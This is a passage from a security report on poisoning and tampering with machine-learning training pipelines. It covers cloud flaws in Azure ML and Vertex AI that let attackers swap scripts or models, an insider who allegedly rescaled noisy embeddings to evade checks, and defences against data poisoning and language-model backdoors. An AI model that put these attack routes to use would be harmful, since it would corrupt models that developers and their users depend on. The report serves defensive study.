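Write access to the training code can also be enough. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker finds a token for a company's code-hosting service on a shared drive and uses it to change a project file. The training environment then fetches the new version and runs it, which gives the attacker control of the SageMaker machine. The token was for a non-Amazon service and needed no Amazon permissions. An attacker who can run code on that machine could presumably also change the data just before training, leaving the stored dataset untouched.

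### Azure: a flaw or intended behaviour?

Microsoft's equivalent service, Azure Machine Learning, keeps many of these files in one storage account. Slides from a 2023 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, list datasets, models, Python scripts and logs among the account's contents. One write permission could therefore cover both the training data and the code that processes it.

Orca Security, a cloud-security company, tested that permission alone by creating a user who could read and write files in the storage account but had no role in the machine-learning service. Azure kept the scripts that start each step of a training pipeline in that storage account. The user replaced one of these scripts, and the next scheduled job ran the replacement.

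The new script ran with the permissions of the machine that executed the job. In one test, it printed a secret from the company's password store into a log that the user could read. In another, the machine's creator owned the Azure subscription (the account through which a company rents Microsoft's services). A single sign-on setting, on by default, let code on the machine act as the machine's creator. The researchers used this to make their storage-only user an owner of the subscription too.

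Microsoft told Orca that this was intended behaviour, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine that runs the jobs. It clarified this in its documentation. It also changed the service to run jobs from a saved snapshot of the code, so editing a script in storage no longer affects existing or scheduled jobs. Microsoft promised to switch off the single sign-on setting by default in a future version. JikGuard's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* covered the finding on 3 July 2025.

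Orca objected that even if the storage account and the machine-learning service count as one security zone, its test user had also reached a password store outside that zone. The objection is fair, although how far an attacker could get depended on what the customer had allowed the machine to do. Microsoft's rule is also hard to guess. An administrator who gives a contractor storage access to upload images has little reason to think that this includes the right to run code.

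The snapshots protect scripts, but Orca mentions no similar change for datasets, so someone with write access to the storage account could probably still alter training data there, as Microsoft's rule would imply.

NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a related method, in which an attacker with excessive storage permissions runs code in other people's notebooks. It also describes a flaw that let someone do this with Azure's Reader role, which is meant for viewing resources. Microsoft's service no longer has that flaw.

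### Vertex AI: from one permission to all storage

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a route in the opposite direction on Google's Vertex AI platform, from the machine-learning service to the storage. The route, described in *ModeLeak*, starts with a user who has permission to create custom training jobs (The Hacker News, November 2024).

A custom job ran the user's code under an identity managed by Google instead of the user's own. That identity could read, write and delete every storage bucket (a named container for files) in the company's project, and create new ones. It could also access every table in BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis. A user with permission to start a training job could therefore reach all this data through the job.

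The researchers listed, read and exported data they should not have been able to access, but they do not report changing any. Judging by the identity's permissions, which included writing to the buckets, an attacker could probably have poisoned any dataset stored there. Unit 42 also found that a malicious model, once a company deployed it, could copy the other deployed models in the same project. This flaw allowed theft through an identity that had only read access. Google fixed both problems.

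A more recent attack on Vertex AI needed no permissions in the victim's project. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes how an attacker could intercept a model while its owner uploaded it. The attacker needed their own Google Cloud project, in any organisation, and the victim's project ID, which is often public.

The flaw was in the Python package that developers use to upload models. If a developer did not choose a storage bucket, the package built a bucket name from the project ID and the region. No two buckets on Google Cloud can have the same name, so an attacker who worked out the name could claim it by creating the bucket first. The package checked that a bucket with that name existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the model to the attacker's bucket.

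The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to swap the file before Google's service read it. In Hadad's tests, an automatic function reacted to the upload in about 0.8 seconds, soon enough to make the swap. The replacement file ran the attacker's code when the victim deployed it. The attack worked only if the victim's project did not already have its default bucket in that region.

Google accepted this as a vulnerability. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 disclosed it on 5 March and that Google added a random element to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. When the article appeared, neither Google's Vertex AI bulletins nor Unit 42 listed a CVE number. The package runs on the customer's side, such as in notebooks and automated training jobs, so each copy needs the update.

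This attacker could change the model because the developer's own software sent it to a bucket the attacker owned. Reviewing the victim's permissions would not have revealed the attacker, because the attacker had none.

In other work from 2026, Unit 42 showed how an attacker could use an AI agent on Vertex AI to compromise a company's whole Google Cloud environment. Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses. As with Microsoft's reply to Orca, the new documentation helps only if customers' administrators read it and adjust their settings.

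### Detecting a thief with a valid login

When a thief uses a data scientist's credentials, the logs record a data scientist reading and writing files, which may be that person's normal work. Because no single entry looks wrong, Hawkins wrote searches for several actions close together.

For a replaced SageMaker model, the search finds any account that did all of the following within 24 hours from the same internet address:

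- listed the company's models
- looked up the details of a model
- checked whether the storage bucket keeps old versions of files
- downloaded a file
- uploaded a file

To find a copied model, Hawkins uses the same search but leaves out the upload. For the notebook attack, he looks for an account that lists the notebooks, creates a start-up configuration, updates a notebook, and stops and starts one. On Azure, his search has to combine the storage logs with the machine-learning service's logs, because neither set shows the whole sequence.

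The searches found the simulated attacks, but Hawkins does not say how often they flag honest staff. A data scientist who downloads a model, improves it and uploads the new version could match most or all of the list. An attacker could avoid a match by spreading the work over several days or changing their internet address between steps. The searches are probably better at catching a hurried intruder who explores the system than one who already knows where everything is.

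They could also miss data poisoning. An attacker who overwrote only a dataset would not need to list the models, so the sequence would not appear. A search for that attack might look for changes to training data by accounts that normally only read it. This would work poorly if the stolen account belonged to someone who updates the dataset every day.

Some logs do not show whose account was used. According to the Black Hat slides, the file share in an Azure Machine Learning workspace accepted only the storage account's name and a secret key, so everyone who used the key would look the same in the log. The custom jobs in *ModeLeak* present a similar problem because they used an identity that belonged to Google's service. The storage log would presumably have shown that identity, so an investigator would have had to match the times of the log entries with those of the training jobs to find the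 user responsible.

### The ByteDance intern

An insider can have the same permissions as a credential thief without stealing anything. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. ByteDance said that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*), and that rumours of tens of millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated. The $10 million figure in the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, came from social media posts.

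ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode (2024), it claimed that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. A court treated the case as a breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages. ByteDance has appealed, and 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a Chinese news report, said on 13 October 2026 that the appeal was still under way.

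The former intern admits interfering but denies poisoning anything. According to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026), he said on a podcast that he had used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, because that intern had been stopping other people's programs.

Former colleagues responded with a technical report that describes a much more serious attack lasting from March to July 2024. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, summarises the report. The colleagues say he first targeted a small image-generation project, which trained on text that another model had already converted into lists of numbers and that was kept on storage shared by the whole group. He allegedly added random noise to the lists and rescaled them to their original overall size, so that automatic checks detected nothing unusual. The model produced only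 blotches of colour. Its developer spent weeks looking for the fault, and training recovered only after the developer stopped using the shared copy.

The colleagues say the attacks later moved to a larger video-generation project and involved changes to model-training code. On 30 July, an engineer found an altered library on one machine. According to the machine's login records, only the intern and the people responsible for the machine had logged in during the period when the faults occurred.

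This account comes from one side, and as of 15 October 2026 the former intern had not publicly responded to it. Reporters at 凤凰网 checked the identities of three named witnesses and found that all three had worked at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on the video project. This makes the document more likely to be genuine but does not confirm its technical claims. The colleagues' dates start about three months earlier than those ByteDance gave when it sued.

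If the claim about the shared storage is true, it shows how someone with write access to storage can corrupt training data without controlling the training system. The alleged aim was to make training fail, which the developer would almost certainly notice, but a backdoor might never have prompted an investigation.

An outsider with a stolen login could have made the same changes but would have known less about the project. The colleagues say the intern attended the daily meetings about the faults and could follow what the engineers planned to check next. A thief would have had to learn this from documents or a stolen chat account. However, the intern's name stood out in the login records because the machine was not his, and a stolen login belonging to someone responsible for the machine would have looked routine.

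星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes a second Chinese case, in which an engineer's old login kept working. His department had moved its files to a new group of servers in the summer of 2024, and the company had told staff they would lose access to the old ones. In September, he logged in to the old servers with his previous password and used the highest administrator rights to delete another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it and destroyed 89 terabytes of data, including years of training material. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. He deleted the data instead of poisoning it, but an outsider with the same password could presumably have used it too.

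## Controls that limit what one account can do to a model

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a thief who has only a password can't log in. It doesn't stop people from misusing their own accounts. A dishonest rater can pass both checks, and so, presumably, could the engineer who deleted 89 terabytes of data with his old password. A stolen access token also normally works without a second check, because programs that log in with tokens usually can't respond to a prompt on a phone.

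Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that standard security procedures don't cover insiders, or attackers who pose as a trusted developer and change an existing dataset. Other controls have to limit what an account can do after login.

### Least privilege and separate approval

Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the permissions its owner needs. For example, someone who steals the login of a data scientist with read-only access can't use it to change the data. The principle doesn't help when the attacker needs the same permission as the account's owner, such as a rater's permission to rate answers or a maintainer's permission to edit a dataset.

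Official guidance supports this kind of restriction in general terms. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to classify data by sensitivity and set access controls to match. It also advises them to protect user feedback to the same standard as other training data.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a later document on AI supply chains, refers readers to the 2025 guidance rather than replacing it. The NSA is among the agencies that issued the later document, but CISA is not. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the 2026 document calls for least-privilege deployment of AI software, meaning that programs should also run with few permissions. This would have helped on Azure and Vertex AI, where a low-level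 user's code ran with more permissions than the user had.

When people do need to change data, an organisation can separate the right to submit a change from the right to approve it. Hugging Face already does this with changes suggested by strangers. If a publisher applied the same rule to its own staff, a thief with one employee's token, or an insider acting alone, could only propose poisoned rows. Getting them accepted would take a second account or a careless reviewer.

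NCSC-NZ similarly recommends that staff keep data from outside the organisation on an isolated system, scan it for poison and other malicious content, and move it to internal storage only if it passes. But reviewers can miss subtle edits that look valid to a person and still affect what a machine learns, and NSA acknowledges that these are harder to defend against. Nobody could approve millions of ratings one by one, so separate approval suits small datasets, code and finished models better than user feedback.

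### Signed versions and rollback

A digital signature is a code that someone calculates from a file using a secret key and others can check using a matching public key. NSA recommends that organisations sign the original version of a dataset, and that anyone who later changes it sign the revised version. It also recommends an append-only ledger, a record where people can add entries but not remove them. Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should abort the run and audit the whole database.

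Signature checks stop an attacker who can write to storage but has no signing key, such as someone who uses a stolen login to overwrite a dataset in Amazon S3. They don't stop an attacker who has also stolen the key, so a company should keep its keys where a storage login doesn't give access to them. NCSC-NZ notes that signatures, like hashes, can't reveal changes made before the source published the data.

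Signed revisions also help after an attack. If a company learns that someone stole an engineer's key on 3 May, it can list every revision signed with that key since then, undo them and keep everyone else's work. If all staff shared one key, the company might have to choose between discarding all the work since 3 May and leaving some of the poison in place.

Rolling back the dataset doesn't repair a model that has already trained on the poisoned data. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites research in which backdoors survived standard safety training, and concludes that further training on clean data may not remove one. The company would have to return to a copy of the model saved before the poison entered and train again from there. Unlike rolling back a dataset, this can be very expensive for a large model.

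### Quotas on each account

In May 2025, NSA also suggested adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues later found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model, however much clean text surrounded them. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* argues from such results that larger datasets may instead make poisoning easier, because the attacker needs no more documents and has more places to put them.

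If a developer can't dilute the poison, it can limit how much each account contributes. If each account may contribute up to k examples, an attacker with m accounts can add at most m × k. With a quota of 5 documents per account, an attacker needs 50 accounts to add 250 documents.

This assumes that every document survives the developer's filters. If only a share s survives, the attacker needs more accounts:

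m = 250 ÷ (k × s)

| Quota per account | All documents survive | Half survive | One in ten survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 document | 250 accounts | 500 | 2,500 |
| 5 documents | 50 accounts | 100 | 500 |
| 50 documents | 5 accounts | 10 | 50 |

How well per-account limits protect a model depends on the cost of an account. If a script can register accounts for free, an attacker can easily get 50. If each account needs a real phone, at the $25 that Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated, 50 accounts cost $1,250 and 500 cost $12,500. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) treat the attacker's cost as roughly proportional to the amount of data they control, because the attacker also has to maintain the accounts and avoid moderators.

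How often the quota resets also matters. If the limit of 5 documents resets every month, one account can add 60 in a year, and five accounts are enough to reach 250. The figure of 250 is not a general safety threshold, because other attacks may need fewer documents or more.

Quotas mainly hinder attackers who register their own accounts. They don't affect someone who can overwrite stored data directly, and they exclude some work by a site's most active honest contributors. For pages collected from the web, where the developer often can't tell which account wrote what, the NSA suggests looking for agreement between websites. For example, a developer could use an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. The attacker would then need to control many sites instead of many accounts.

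### Deep Partition Aggregation

A quota limits the amount of poison but doesn't guarantee that this amount is harmless. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed a training method that gives such a guarantee for individual predictions. It works for classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories:

1. Calculate a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of, say, 50 parts.
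2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show each new input to all 50 models and choose the category with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another to a different part. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. They also fixed the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so an unchanged part always produces the same model. A poisoned example can therefore affect only one model and change only one vote.

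Suppose 30 of the 50 models label a photograph "cat", 12 label it "dog" and 8 choose other categories. The worst that one added example can do is move a vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the gap by two. After nine such examples, the vote is tied at 21 each. The method breaks ties by a fixed order of categories. If "cat" comes first in that order, the prediction is certain to survive nine added examples, and if "dog" comes first, it is certain to survive only eight. In general:

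guaranteed changes = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Deleting an example counts as one change, but altering one counts as two because the new version may belong to a different part. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers only four altered examples.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, though *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger wouldn't fool the model if it were trained without poisoned data.

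Levine and Feizi tested the method on several image datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The last column below gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still had a correct and guaranteed label.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
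| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

The guarantee cannot exceed half the number of parts, so a large guarantee requires many parts, which leaves each model with less data to learn from. This matters little for digits, which are simple enough to learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the guarantee.

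The method works far better against an attacker who can change labels but not images, as someone with an annotator's account might. In that case, every model can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be split into separate parts. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and half of the test images would still be classified correctly with 392 labels changed.

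### Splitting the data by account

The guarantee applies to individual examples, so with a quota of 5 per account, a guarantee against nine malicious examples covers only one malicious account. A developer could probably do better by hashing the account's name instead of the example. All of an account's contributions would then go into the same part and could change only one vote, however many there were. In the photograph example, with ties going to "cat", the prediction would stay the same with up to nine malicious accounts. This is an inference from Levine and Feizi's proof, which covers examples rather than accounts.

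Splitting the training data by account would work well against someone who steals a contributor's login, because the thief would get only one vote however much they uploaded. It would give little protection where registration is free, since an attacker could exceed the guarantee by opening a tenth account. Very active accounts would also make some parts much larger than others, which might reduce accuracy.

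The method is poorly suited to large language models. To guarantee that 250 added documents can't change a prediction, a developer would need to split the training data into at least 500 parts. The largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiment had 260 billion tokens, so each part would have about 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, while the model in the experiment had 13 billion. Combining the votes of 500 such small models wouldn't supply knowledge that nearly all of them lack.

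Voting also requires the models to choose from the same short list of answers, but two chatbots can give the same correct answer in different words. The models could vote on one word at a time, but several words are often reasonable, so many votes would be close and the guarantees weak. A reward model might suit voting better, because it can choose between two answers, and the developer knows which rater supplied each judgement.

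*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantee by using each example in several models. Better ways of splitting the data may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of that limit, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

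### Mithridates: how much poison a pipeline can take

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected most engineers not to rebuild their training pipelines around a research defence. They developed Mithridates to measure how much data an attacker must control before a model trained in an existing pipeline learns a backdoor. It then searches for ways to raise that amount by changing only ordinary settings, such as how fast the model learns.

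To measure how well a pipeline resists poisoning, the engineer plants a harmless test backdoor, a random pattern that covers 5% of an input and always comes with the same label. The engineer trains the model repeatedly, raising the poisoned share of the data from 0.001% to 1%, and records how often the pattern produces the planted label. The resistance point is roughly the poisoned share at which this success rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

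Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose a large pattern because models learn it easily, so a realistic, less visible trigger should need more poisoned data. An attacker would gain nothing from an even larger pattern, since a patch that big can fool an unpoisoned model.

The table shows the paper's results before and after a search for more resistant settings. The paper gives resistance points as percentages of the training data. The table converts these to numbers of examples, then to the number of accounts an attacker would need under a quota of 5.

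| Dataset | Accuracy | Poisoned examples needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 21 → 72 | 5 → 15 |
| CelebA (smiling faces) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 50 → 197 | 10 → 40 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 89.3% → 86.5% | 3 → 16 | 1 → 4 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 57.9% → 54.6% | 51 → 128 | 11 → 26 |
| RTE (pairs of texts) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 10 → 39 | 2 → 8 |

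With the usual settings, three images out of 50,000 were enough to plant the test backdoor in the CIFAR-10 model, so a quota of five would not have stopped an attacker with only one account. More realistic backdoors required more images. One with a single-pixel trigger needed about 97 before the search and 294 after it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested federated learning, with CIFAR-10 divided among 100 participants. The number of participants an attacker had to control rose from four to nine. This result is already expressed in participants, so it doesn't depend on an assumption about quotas.

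Raising the CIFAR-10 model's resistance about ninefold reduced its accuracy to 74.5%, and an increase of about a hundredfold reduced accuracy to 46.9%. The more resistant settings also made the model worse at recognising cats after the researchers had removed 90% of the cat pictures. A model that doesn't learn small patterns in its data will fail to learn some backdoors, but also some rare, legitimate cases.

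These experiments used image models and a text classifier that were small even by 2023 standards. The resistance point is also expressed as a share of the data, whereas the later work on language models suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more. A percentage measured on a small dataset may therefore not hold for a much larger one.

### Finding the poisoned examples

The NSA recommends using anomaly detection before every training run to find examples that differ statistically from the rest. But it calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and says it is impractical to prescribe precise methods. NCSC-NZ says prevention is often more effective than detection.

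*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* reports recent tests of detectors on 100 poisoned examples. Most detectors found none of them. The language-model judge found 4.1%. The best detector found 38.8%, but about 63% of the examples it flagged were harmless.

If the best detector worked equally well on Souly and colleagues' documents, an attacker would need to submit about 409 to get 250 past it. With a quota of 5 documents per account, that would take 82 accounts instead of the 50 needed without detection. With the language-model judge, it would take 53. Detection at this level forces the attacker to use more documents and accounts but doesn't prevent the attack.

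Each poisoned example paired a request for a question on a topic such as linear algebra with a suitable question. The examples were meant to make the trained model reveal questions that other users had contributed, so the test doesn't show how well these detectors find backdoors.

The same study compared two levels of access. In one test, the model revealed 2.4% of the other users' questions almost word for word without an attack. This rose to 8.4% when the attacker could submit both questions and answers, but only to 3.5% when the attacker could just chat with the model and the company saved the conversations. Restricting users to the chat window therefore prevented most of the increase.

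Esfandiari and colleagues are more optimistic about detection. They prove that a statistical test can detect any effective poisoning of a dataset, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. In experiments on image datasets, their test made about as few errors as the best existing methods. But the proof guarantees only that detection is better than guessing, and it assumes that the data source was once clean. The test therefore suits a trusted dataset that a thief later changes, but not a dataset that was already poisoned when it was uploaded.

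Monitoring the finished model is unlikely to make up for weak filters. The NSA suggests that sudden, dramatic changes in performance point to an attack, while slow ones are more likely to come from natural changes in the data. But Esfandiari and colleagues point out that many poisoning attacks don't change a model's measured performance.

*AI Integrity* (2026) argues that even extraordinarily accurate filters are inadequate for datasets of trillions of tokens, and that realistic filters discard enough harmless text to make the model less capable. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that some adaptive attacks evade its filter for multimodal data. It also warns that a filter may remove more data from some sources than from others, and that removing data doesn't prove its contributor meant harm.

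Banning the account behind every flagged example could remove more honest users than attackers. This would have happened in the crowdsourcing test with the best detector if each example had come from a different person.
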